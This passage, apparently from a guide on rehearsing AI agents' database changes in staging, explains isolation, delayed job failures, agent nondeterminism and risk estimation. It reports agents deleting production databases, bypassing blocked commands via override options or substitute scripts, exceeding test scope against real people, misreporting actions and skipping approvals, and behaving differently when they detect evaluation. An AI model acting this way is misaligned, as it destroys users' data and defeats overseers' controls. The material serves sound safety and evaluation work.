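A label such as "APP_ENV=staging" is just a setting, so anyone who copies the settings file also copies the label. Madden mentions a request to change one field that ended with 87 tables deleted because the project's settings file pointed at production.

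Hostnames often don't identify a production database either. The two databases discussed on Railway's forum had addresses beginning with "maglev" and "zephyr", and the second was named "railway", none of which indicates production. A hostname can also be misleading, because developers sometimes connect to a remote database through a tunnel, which makes it appear at "localhost", the usual name for one's own computer.

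If the rehearsal uses a full branch, the data won't show whether a connection leads to the branch or to production, since both contain the same customers. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and won't run a migration that expects a different version. This would stop many migrations aimed at the wrong database. But a new branch inherits its parent's marker, so this check can't tell them apart.

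The provider's own records are better evidence, because a wrong label on the developer's computer doesn't affect them. A program could use them to check each destructive command as follows:

1. Take the address or identifier from the command itself, not from the name of the task.
2. Using the same key as the command, ask the provider which account, project and environment that resource belongs to.
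3. Compare the identifier with a list of the resources created for this rehearsal, and stop if it isn't there.
4. Try to read something harmless in production from inside the rehearsal. If the attempt succeeds, isolation has failed, whatever the labels say.

The third step would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the production volume wasn't on the list. It would also have stopped the July case if the program checked the shadow address as well as the main one. The fourth step can miss problems with keys it doesn't try. At PocketOS, a test with staging's normal key could have passed even though the more powerful key was in another file.

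The agent shouldn't be able to skip or edit these checks. Madden observes that when a warning blocks a command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option.

### What isolation costs

Telling an agent to stay away from production does not isolate it. PocketOS had given its agent rules against destructive commands. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*.

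Blocking particular commands is also weak. Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that couldn't use the usual command for deleting files, so it wrote a Python program that did the same thing. He concludes that an agent working in development should have no route to production at all. There are three main ways to remove the route, and each makes the rehearsal less like production:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the rehearsal no longer tests |
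|---|---|---|
| Keys that work only in the rehearsal | Damage through the keys the agent was given | The live key's scope, limits and expiry |
| A separate cloud account | Damage to production through the cloud provider | Production's quotas, account-wide rules and manually created resources |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Damage through a stray key, and messages to outsiders | The behaviour of any outside service |

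Restricted keys reduce fidelity the least, because the release system can check some properties of the live key separately. They protect production only if the agent can't find a stronger key, so the agent's machine shouldn't contain any other keys.

A separate account protects against more mistakes, because a command such as "terraform destroy" can't delete production with a key that has no access to the production account. Grigorev says he would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but considers them too much work for one person. He chose a separate Terraform project, deletion protection, and nightly backups stored independently of the database. These reduce the damage from a mistake, but the agent can still reach production.

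Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even after the agent found the key, because the command had to reach Railway over the internet. Of the remedies, it also reduces staging's fidelity to production the most. Correct patches failed in Amazon's tests because traffic was blocked, and a staging task that involves Railway can't do much without contacting it. A team can allow a few necessary addresses, but if Railway's is among them, the agent can again send it a deletion command.

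Protection against deletion can create a difference between the environments. If the booking company protects only its production database, a change that replaces the database will work in the preview and fail in production, though no data is lost. The company can catch this failure in the preview by turning on the same protection there, as long as the system that cleans up old previews can turn it off.

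Prisma plans a service that would let an agent request a migration without having database credentials. The service would copy the production database, try the migration on the copy and report the result. Madden says users will know "with certainty" whether a migration is safe to deploy. The design would prevent the agent from damaging production with a stray command, but Madden's claim is too strong because the copy would have no customers holding locks and would contain no information about the payment plans stored with the company's provider.

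## Scheduled jobs and delayed effects

Prisma's planned service would report on a migration as soon as the trial on the copy finished. The booking company's script could pass that trial and still cause a failure at 2 a.m. the next day.

The company's telephone staff sell trips through a separate sales system with its own list of customers. Every night an import copies that list, and the day's phone bookings, into the booking database. On the night after the clean-up, it goes wrong:

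1. The import looks up each customer number from the sales system. It can't find record 4571, which the script deleted, so it tries to create the record again.
2. The database rejects the row under the new rule, because record 120 already has that email address.
3. The import adds all its customers in one transaction, so this error also cancels the records of people who bought their first trip by phone that day.
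4. A separate step loads the phone bookings. No rule in the database requires a booking's customer to exist, so this step succeeds.

In the morning, staff find trips with no customer attached. Removing the rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the import would then recreate all 3,000 duplicates. The company has to change the import so that it translates 4571 into 120.

### Jobs that never run in the preview

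The preview would probably not have run the import at all. The hosting service Vercel runs scheduled jobs, often called "cron jobs", only on production deployments, according to its *Managing Cron Jobs*. Netlify's previews don't run jobs on their schedule either, according to its *Scheduled Functions*. GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated tasks, runs scheduled tasks only from the default branch, normally the main version of the code, according to its *Events that trigger workflows*. If an agent edits such a task in a pull request, the new version won't run on schedule until somebody merges it.

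These restrictions help isolate previews. Deno, another hosting service, runs cron jobs on branch deployments as well as in production. That makes previews more realistic, but ten previews with a real address list and a working mail connection could send every customer ten extra reminders.

The PostgreSQL extension pg_cron runs scheduled jobs inside the database and keeps its list of jobs in a table, so a branch can contain the whole list and still run none of them. Neon's *The pg_cron extension* states that jobs run only while the database's compute is active. Databricks suspends an idle database after 24 hours by default, and customers can set the limit anywhere from 60 seconds to seven days, according to its *Scale to zero*. With a short limit, a branch that exists for two days may be active only for the 40 minutes in which the agent uses it.

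Neon also offers triggers that start a program outside the database on a schedule. According to Neon's *Update a trigger*, a trigger that a branch inherited stays disabled after an edit unless the same request enables it. An agent that changes the schedule and waits could easily see no errors and conclude that the change worked, even though the trigger never ran.

A copy of production can also start running jobs unexpectedly. A hot standby is a second database server that continuously copies production's data and can take over from it. According to the pg_cron documentation, scheduled jobs don't run on a hot standby, but they start automatically when somebody promotes it to an independent server. A team that creates staging by promoting a standby may therefore get all of production's scheduled jobs, including any that email customers.

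### The observation window

Even if a preview environment runs scheduled jobs, it may not exist when they are due. If a job runs once every period P and a preview lasting time T starts at a random moment, the chance that the job runs during the preview is T/P, or 100% if T is at least P.

| Job runs | Chance of a run in 40 minutes | Chance of a run in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 67% | 100% |
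| Nightly | 2.8% | 100% |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 29% |
| Monthly | 0.09% | 6.7% |
| Yearly | 0.008% | 0.5% |

Prisma (2026) announced in July that its hosting service deletes a preview and its database after 48 hours without new code. Supabase, another database company, deletes a preview branch when somebody merges or closes the pull request, according to its *Branching*, so a quick approval leaves less time to test the change in the preview.

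Rehearsals don't usually start at random times. If engineers start them between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., a 40-minute rehearsal can't include the 2 a.m. import.

Observing one run may not be enough, because some jobs process only what has changed since their previous run. Such a job may work the first time after a migration and fail the second. A rehearsal must last two full periods of the job's schedule to guarantee two runs.

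### Outages with a delayed trigger

The formula gives the chance of seeing a run, but the run may not reveal the fault. On 18 November 2025, a job that ran every five minutes caused a long outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05, which let users see details of more tables.

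The job queried that database to build a list of "features", the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise automated visitors. The query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned extra copies of many columns. The list grew from about 60 features to more than 200, and the software that routes traffic crashed because its limit was 200. Cloudflare recorded the first customer errors at 11:28 and restored most traffic by 14:30.

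A job scheduled every five minutes would run eight times in a 40-minute rehearsal, but the rehearsal would have revealed this fault only if it included both the job and the software that read the list. The query also had to run on a machine that already had the new permissions. At first only some machines had them, so the job produced good lists on some runs and bad lists on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again. As with the lock queue, several normal runs in a row could therefore be luck.

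Other delays are too long for a staging test to cover. In early 2023, Google staff set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one parameter blank. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). After the term ended, it deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper, because it sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. The fund, which had about 615,000 members, suffered outages from 3 May 2024, as Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription* reported. Checking the new cloud's settings on the first day might have revealed the end date, if the system displayed it.

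Some faults appear only when something else in the system changes, however much time passes. Cloudflare describes a configuration error made on 6 June 2025 that involved a service not yet in use. The error had no effect and set off no alerts until it contributed to an outage on 14 July. Running the same configuration for a week or a month in an otherwise unchanged staging copy wouldn't have exposed it.

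Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe Gandalf, a system that monitors the release of changes across Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most catastrophic problems in Azure occurred within an hour of a release. Gandalf therefore checks the hour before and after each deployment for immediate faults, and a 30-day window for slower ones. In one example, it detected a fault more than 32 hours after the deployment.

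The Azure finding is only partly reassuring about rehearsals because it comes from production, where customers were already using the system and its jobs were already running. Slow faults are also harder to trace to their cause. About 45% of Azure's clusters received several deployments a day, so a fault that appeared two days later could have come from any of them.

### Retries, expiry and slow growth

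Many delayed effects have causes other than scheduled jobs, such as webhook retries. A webhook is a message that one company's system sends to another's when something happens, such as a payment. If the receiver doesn't accept it, the sender tries again later. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, retries eight times over four hours, according to its *Updates to webhook retry mechanism*. Each retry sends the original contents to the address that was set when the event happened.

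If one of the booking company's partners does the same, a message about customer 4571 could arrive hours after the script has deleted that record. If the agent's change also moves the receiving address and closes the old one, the retries will still go to the old one.

Retry schedules can also differ between test and live systems. *Webhook retries*, from the payments company Circle, lists six retries in testing and 11 in production, with growing delays. The delays add up to about 77 minutes in testing and about 36 hours in production, so a receiver that is down for two hours would miss the message in testing but get it in production. A test also can't show what happens when a message arrives a day and a half late.

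The booking company's change could cause several other problems after the preview has gone:

- Backups. Suppose the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, and the script merges a married couple who share an email address. If they notice on day 31, the last backup from before the change no longer exists.
- Billing. At the end of each month, a job invoices employers for their staff's business trips. Some customers kept one record for work and another for holidays. After the merge, their employers may receive the bill for both.
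- Certificates. A program renews the website's security certificate automatically. If the agent's change blocks the address that this program uses, the site will work normally until the current certificate expires, perhaps two months later.
- Memory. A program that fails to release 50 MB an hour uses an extra 33 MB in a 40-minute rehearsal, which nobody would notice. It takes almost a week to fill 8 GB. If the team releases new code every day, each release restarts the program and clears its memory, so the first crash may come during a holiday.

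Disk space can run out in the same gradual way. pg_cron records every run in a table, and a job that runs every ten seconds adds 8,640 rows a day. Neon recommends scheduling another job to delete old rows.

### When agents schedule jobs

Agents also create scheduled jobs, and setting up a job successfully is little evidence that it will work. Neon's page on pg_cron includes a sample job that is supposed to archive old orders every Sunday at 2:00. The first command defines a list called "OldOrders" and copies those orders to an archive. The second uses the list to delete the orders from the main table.

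In PostgreSQL, a list defined this way exists only within a single command, so the second command will fail. PostgreSQL will also undo the copying, because it treats commands sent together as one transaction. But pg_cron stores a job's commands as text without running them first. An agent that scheduled the sample on Monday would receive a job number and report success, and the job would fail six days later. Running the commands once on a branch would expose the mistake immediately.

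*Words to World* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated smart home, where agents had to control devices over time. Set-ups using the coding agents Codex and Claude Code often submitted scheduled workflows, but the devices were not in the required state at later checkpoints. These tasks are very different from database migrations, but both require the agent to check the result after the job has run.

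### Listing the jobs and running them by hand

The easiest remedy is to list every job that reads or changes the affected data. An agent can do much of this in minutes by querying pg_cron's table of jobs and searching the repository for the files that hold Vercel, Netlify and GitHub schedules. These files won't include every schedule, because Vercel is replacing its cron jobs with a feature that also lets programs create schedules while they run.

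The booking company's import may not be on any of these lists, because the sales system might start it. If production keeps a log of who uses the customer table, that log is a better guide. A month of past entries covers every monthly job without any waiting. It still won't show a yearly job, or a spreadsheet that somebody fills from last week's export.

The agent can run each job by hand. Netlify has a "Run now" button that works in previews, and Vercel users can call the job's URL directly. GitHub lets people start a job manually on another branch if its file already exists on the default branch and allows manual runs. A new job therefore can't run this way until somebody merges it.

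For the import, the agent would need a copy of last night's data from the sales system. It could clean up a branch, run the import there and see the error within minutes.

A manual run can still differ from a scheduled one. Some web applications redirect "/api/cron" to "/api/cron/", with a slash at the end. A browser follows the redirect and the job runs, but Vercel's scheduler doesn't follow redirects. In production the job would never start, and the attempt wouldn't appear in the logs.

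Running jobs one at a time also won't show how they affect one another. A user on Vercel's forum wanted a preview environment with working schedules for this reason (andy-8337, *Workaround for CRON jobs on Preview*). The user's team planned to create a separate production project just to call the preview's jobs, which the user called "incredibly hacky and not terribly secure".

Vercel also warns that its scheduler may occasionally miss a run or start the same one twice, and that it doesn't retry failed runs. If a job takes longer than the interval between runs, two copies can run at once. An agent can reproduce these conditions by running a job twice, starting two copies together and skipping a run. If a job is meant to add 10 to a customer's credit once, running it twice may add 20, an error that a single run wouldn't show.

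### Moving the clock forward

To test month-end billing on 10 March, a team can set the preview's date to 31 March. This works well for a program that reads the time from one place and depends on nothing outside the preview. Otherwise, parts of the system may use different dates.

If only the application's clock moves, a query that selects bookings "older than 90 days" still uses the database server's clock, which the customer of a hosted database usually can't change. Outside services also keep real time. A payment provider won't collect an instalment due on 31 March when only the preview's clock has reached that date, although some providers offer a simulated clock for test accounts. Many cloud services reject signed requests whose timestamps are too far from the current time. If the preview's clock moves past the expiry date of another company's certificate, the preview will refuse to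 connect to that company's service. These failures are false alarms, but they can stop the billing job before it reaches the code the team wanted to test.

Moving the preview's clock straight from 10 to 31 March skips three weeks of nightly imports, so billing runs on data that production would never have. The team should move the clock forward one day at a time and run each day's jobs in order. Even then, a memory leak won't appear unless the preview also handles three weeks' worth of work.

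*ReLiveGym* (2026) avoids much of this disagreement by replaying weeks of events to an agent and running the agent's scheduled jobs at the matching points in the replay. This works well for an agent that mainly responds to news or other recorded events. It is less useful for the booking company, because a recording of March contains the payment provider's responses to the old customer records, not to the merged ones.

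### Keeping the environment for a full cycle

The simplest alternative is to keep the preview running until every job has run. Prisma lets customers "pin" a preview so that the service doesn't delete it, and Supabase offers persistent branches. The team must also turn the schedules on and keep the database from suspending. The branch's data grows older over time, so the last jobs run on a less accurate copy than the first jobs did.

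Several successful runs in staging don't show that a scheduled job will keep running. *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation*, a developer's post on Atlassian's forum, describes a job set to run every five minutes in a newly installed staging environment. It ran at 13:27, 13:32 and 13:37 on 9 August 2026, then stopped without an error. Anyone who watched for only 15 minutes would have concluded that it worked.

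Waiting for a full cycle of the monthly billing job would delay the booking company's change by a month, during which customers would create about 60 more duplicates. The company would do better to run the job by hand on a fresh branch, once before the clean-up and once after it, and compare the invoices. By that afternoon, it would know which employers' bills had changed, if any.

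## Whether the agent behaves the same way in rehearsal

The invoice comparison predicts next month's bills only if production runs the same clean-up script. Suppose the agent reports success and the manager replies, "Looks good, please do it in production." If the release system then runs the saved script, it makes the same change that the agent rehearsed. But the agent might treat the reply as a new task and work through it again, in which case it would run commands in production that nobody has tried.

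### A frozen change and a live agent

A language model usually chooses each piece of its output at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can lead to different commands. An early difference also changes what the agent reads next. An agent that kept the oldest record in each group of duplicates in the preview may keep the most recently used one in production, which is just as defensible but moves different bookings. If a task has 30 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each, it will repeat the whole sequence about 55% of the time (0.98^30). Most of the differences will be harmless, but the rehearsal won't have tested them.

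An agent may also meet obstacles in production that it didn't meet in the preview, and a smooth rehearsal doesn't show how it will respond to them. For example, the command that adds the uniqueness rule may have to wait for a lock and be cancelled when it reaches the time limit. A saved script would stop with an error, but an agent may look for a workaround, perhaps raising the limit or disconnecting the analyst whose report holds the lock. The agent at PocketOS improvised when a credential didn't match.

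Runs of the same agent can differ in more serious ways. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, so someone who watched only one run would probably have seen nothing wrong.

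The booking company can avoid this uncertainty by freezing the change. The agent saves its script, and the release system calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The manager approves that checksum, and the release system runs the file without the agent. If the script fails, the agent can write a new version, which needs its own rehearsal.

Even when the script is frozen, data, traffic and settings still differ between the preview and production. The script may contain a step that runs only when LIVE_PAYMENTS is true, which the rehearsal skips if that setting is off in the preview. And if the script asks a language model whether two records belong to the same person, the answers can change between the rehearsal and the production run.

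A frozen script also can't adapt. If somebody renames a column after the rehearsal, an agent would probably work around the change, but the script will stop. Stopping is usually better for a deletion, so the script should check its assumptions and stop if any fail. If it deleted 3,000 records in the rehearsal and finds 3,400 to delete in production, it should stop before deleting any.

### What pinning the agent's parts achieves

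An agent that answers refund requests or responds to alerts at night has to choose its actions as it goes, so there is no finished change to freeze before release. The company is releasing the agent itself, and the most it can do is pin the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools.

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, published in October 2026, describes how this can go wrong on Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosting agents. By default, Foundry sends users to the newest version of an agent, so a team that creates a version for testing may release it by accident. The order of the steps is therefore important:

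1. Pin live traffic to the version that customers already use.
2. Create the candidate and record its exact version.
3. Test that version before any customer can reach it.
4. Promote the recorded version. Asking the system for the "latest" one at this point could release something newer that nobody tested.

Microsoft treats each region as a separate release, because the available models, tools and settings can differ. It also advises teams to manage an agent's instructions like code, with version control, peer review and a way to roll back.

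These steps ensure that customers get the agent the team tested, but the agent's actions can still vary because it chooses its output partly at random and reads different material in production. In Microsoft's training course *Configure multi-environment agent deployment strategies*, for example, staging holds anonymised data and production holds live data. Pinning also doesn't stop an outside service from changing its replies. Microsoft leaves permissions, dependencies and business outcomes to the customer's team.

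### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Since a live agent won't repeat itself exactly, the useful forecast is how often it will do something it shouldn't. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested such forecasts at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
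2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to count known kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model.

The team used about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and misleading conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. It made its final GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at the production results. It tested the earlier releases in hindsight.

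The simplest question was whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The team compared its simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have provoked bad responses before. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had found no bad responses from any of the models and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

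Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but overall they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It is most useful when behaviour changes a lot, which a team can't know beforehand.

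### Where the forecasts went wrong

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate actually tripled. The simulation was better at detecting the behaviour than at estimating its frequency, since a simulated release of GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, would have revealed it before customers saw it.

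Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of error. GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, and users might talk differently to a new model. The test system might also differ from the production system. To tell these apart, the team had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own time in production as well. This gave three rates to compare:

- Environment error is the difference between GPT-5.4's real rate and its simulated rate on its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so what differs is the system around them.
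- Prefix error is the difference between the simulated rates on GPT-5.4's conversations and on GPT-5.2's. Here the system is the same and the conversations differ.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was response-generation software that differed from production's, and has since fixed this.

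This is unusually direct evidence about rehearsing an agent, because the same model, continuing the same kind of conversation, misbehaved at a very different rate in its developer's test system than in production. The booking company's preview probably differs from production in many more ways than OpenAI's test system did.

### A simulator that passes for real

The main study generated only one response per conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and outside systems. OpenAI couldn't let an unreleased model make those calls on live systems because it might do the damage the team wanted to forecast. Instead, the team had a language model imitate the tools, and tested this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

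The simulator worked much better with four kinds of added context:

- The original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any error.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can actually run commands that don't need the network.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results.
- Read-only access to network services.

A second model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the added context, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of context, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

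A simulation can look real to a judge without predicting a change's consequences. A simulated payment provider may reply "deleted", just as the real one would, but that reply doesn't show the cancelled instalments. Likewise, "3,000 rows deleted" looks as real as "3,011 rows deleted", though the extra 11 rows may be customer records that should have been kept.

With read-only access, the simulator can look up what a service contains now, but it has to invent what would happen after a deletion. The judge may also have missed things that another judge would catch. The team tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although they also improved the judge during that time.

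When GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This supports using the simulator to forecast what an agent will try to do, but not how its actions will affect a database.

### Signs that give a test away

An agent may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from production. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The production conversations it mislabelled mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help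 with schoolwork. It labelled simulated releases as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for production conversations.

A preview environment can be full of clues that it is a test, such as 50 customers called "Test User" or the setting "LIVE_PAYMENTS=false". An agent that recognises them might take more care than it would in production, so the rehearsal would miss harm the agent could do there. Or it might take less care because nothing is at stake, which would cause false alarms. Taking less care in tests becomes dangerous if the agent ever mistakes production for a test.

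*HarvestBench* (2026) provides some evidence that agents take more care when they know they are being tested. Its agents play a farming game in which they must give something up to avoid running over animals. When the instructions stated that this was an evaluation and that somebody was recording the agents' actions, Anthropic's Sonnet killed 10% of the animals instead of 19%. Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, showed no significant change. When the instructions added that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both killed fewer than 1%. Telling the agents what the test measured had a much larger effect than telling them that it was a test. If the booking company's agent knows that the manager will look only at the error log, its rehearsal may predict little else about how it will behave in production.

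Relabelling the environment as production is unlikely to help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that the situation was real use still classified it as a test 15% to 55% of the time. A team also can't rely on the agent to say when it suspects a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions testing in safety tests and in real use, but warns that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

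### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

An unrealistic environment or an unusual task can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two cues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They started from Petri, a testing tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the tool results for another. To make it more realistic, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code. They then had a model summarise the tasks from AISI staff's real Claude Code sessions and ran those tasks in the simulated environment.

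Most models did worse than chance when they tried to pick the imitation from a pair of transcripts, and the best was right only 62% of the time, so the environment had become fairly convincing. But the models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high.

Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does less harm to a forecast if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. Removing duplicate customers is ordinary work, so a good preview of it might not seem strange to the agent. Testing whether the agent would repeat the PocketOS deletion would be much harder, because an unexplained production key in a nearby file looks like a trap. An agent that leaves the key alone may have done so because it suspected a test.

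The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones are harder to fool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two improvements to Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In the first, the model playing the user and tools drafts several versions of each step, revises them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keeps the most realistic. The second, a deployment scaffold, runs the model under test inside real agent software such as Claude Code, so that the model's instructions and tool descriptions match those of real use.

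The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the tested model judged the test more realistic than a real session. A model that couldn't tell them apart would score 50%.

| Model under test | Drafting and criticism, general scenarios | Deployment scaffold, coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not included | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
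| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Using both methods together worked better than either alone, but most of these models could still recognise nearly every test. The scores are much worse than those for AISI's imitation of ordinary work, probably in part because Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke misconduct, so their tasks seem odd even when run in real agent software.

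The added realism also changed which faults appeared. Crude tests tend to involve a plainly harmful request, which the model refuses. In the more realistic tests, where the harm was part of routine work, Sonnet 4.6 complied more often. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and skipped steps that required approval. Both faults could easily damage a production database. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests, so an unrealistic test can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it.

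### Telling an agent that its target is real

In the worst of the July 2026 runs, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

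In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to make room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real, and let the model continue from there.

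The additions made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued to 3 of 25.

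Järviniemi and colleagues attribute this to "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this reasoning, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

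Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack even when, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear one when asked simply whether the maintainer was real. Still, a manager who asks the booking company's agent whether its script could affect real customers may get a sensible answer that doesn't predict what the agent will do halfway through the job.

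The HarvestBench and AISI results are consistent with each other. Sonnet behaved better when it learned that it was being evaluated, but Mythos 5 did not behave better when it learned that its target was real. Together, the results suggest that telling an agent that it is in production is a poor safeguard. An explicit prohibition is better, but its failure rate of 3 in 25 is too high for it to replace isolation.

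Agents can also have good reason to think production is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In each case, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Models sometimes reason that they are in a simulation even in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use. They therefore advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model has described its surroundings as simulated.

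Good behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In a wider set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also recognised the purpose of the test much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

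GPT-5.5 never attempted the final stage either, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The booking company should look for the same distinction in its own logs. If the agent tried three times to reach the payment provider and a blocked connection stopped it each time, only the block prevented harm, and production can't have that block because the application needs to reach the provider.

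## What a clean rehearsal proves, and how it is read

A harmful change can pass a rehearsal even if the agent behaves exactly as it would in production. How much a clean result should reassure the manager depends on how often changes are harmful and what share of those the rehearsal exposes.

Suppose the booking company prepared 400 database changes last year, 20 of them harmful. Rehearsals exposed 12 of the 20, and the company didn't release those. Eight of the 388 changes that passed (2.1%) did damage. The risk was 5% before the rehearsal, so a clean result cut it by more than half.

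### Calculating the remaining risk

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer from three quantities:

- h is the chance that a change is harmful, here 20 in 400, or 5%.
- s is the chance that the rehearsal exposes a harmful change, here 12 in 20, or 60%.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless change fails. It is zero in this example.

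The chance that a change is harmful although its rehearsal was clean is:

P(harm given clean) = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

With the company's figures, that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.95), or 2.1%.

Riskier changes are still more likely to do harm after the same clean rehearsal. If one in five deletions of customer records does harm, a clean rehearsal lowers the risk to 9.1%, compared with 0.2% for changes to the wording of a web page if one in 200 of those does harm.

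False alarms make a failed rehearsal much less informative but barely change the risk that remains after a clean one. If 20% of harmless changes had failed rehearsal, the company would have had 76 false alarms last year along with the 12 real ones. The risk after a clean result would still have been only 2.6%, but 86% of failures would have been false alarms. The team could easily have got used to dismissing them.

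The company can count only the harms it discovers. If three more of last year's changes corrupted some records without anyone noticing, the rehearsals exposed 12 of 23 harmful changes, and the risk after a clean result was 2.8%. To estimate s, the company has to record what happens after each release, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts of misbehaviour.

### Three conditions for exposing a harm

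A rehearsal exposes a harm only if three things happen:

1. The trigger is present. The lock queue needs a slow report that is already running, and the script's crash on phone numbers needs a row with a phone number in the email field.
2. The effect appears. The script did send deletion requests to the payment mock, but the mock had no payment plans to cancel.
3. Somebody or something checks for it. If the script merges all the customers who have no email address, the damage is there on a full branch, but a test that only registers a new customer won't find it.

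The value of s is the product of the three chances, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. If each is 85%, s is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so a rehearsal that does fairly well at every stage still misses about four harms in ten. If any of the three is zero for a particular harm, improving the other two won't help catch it.

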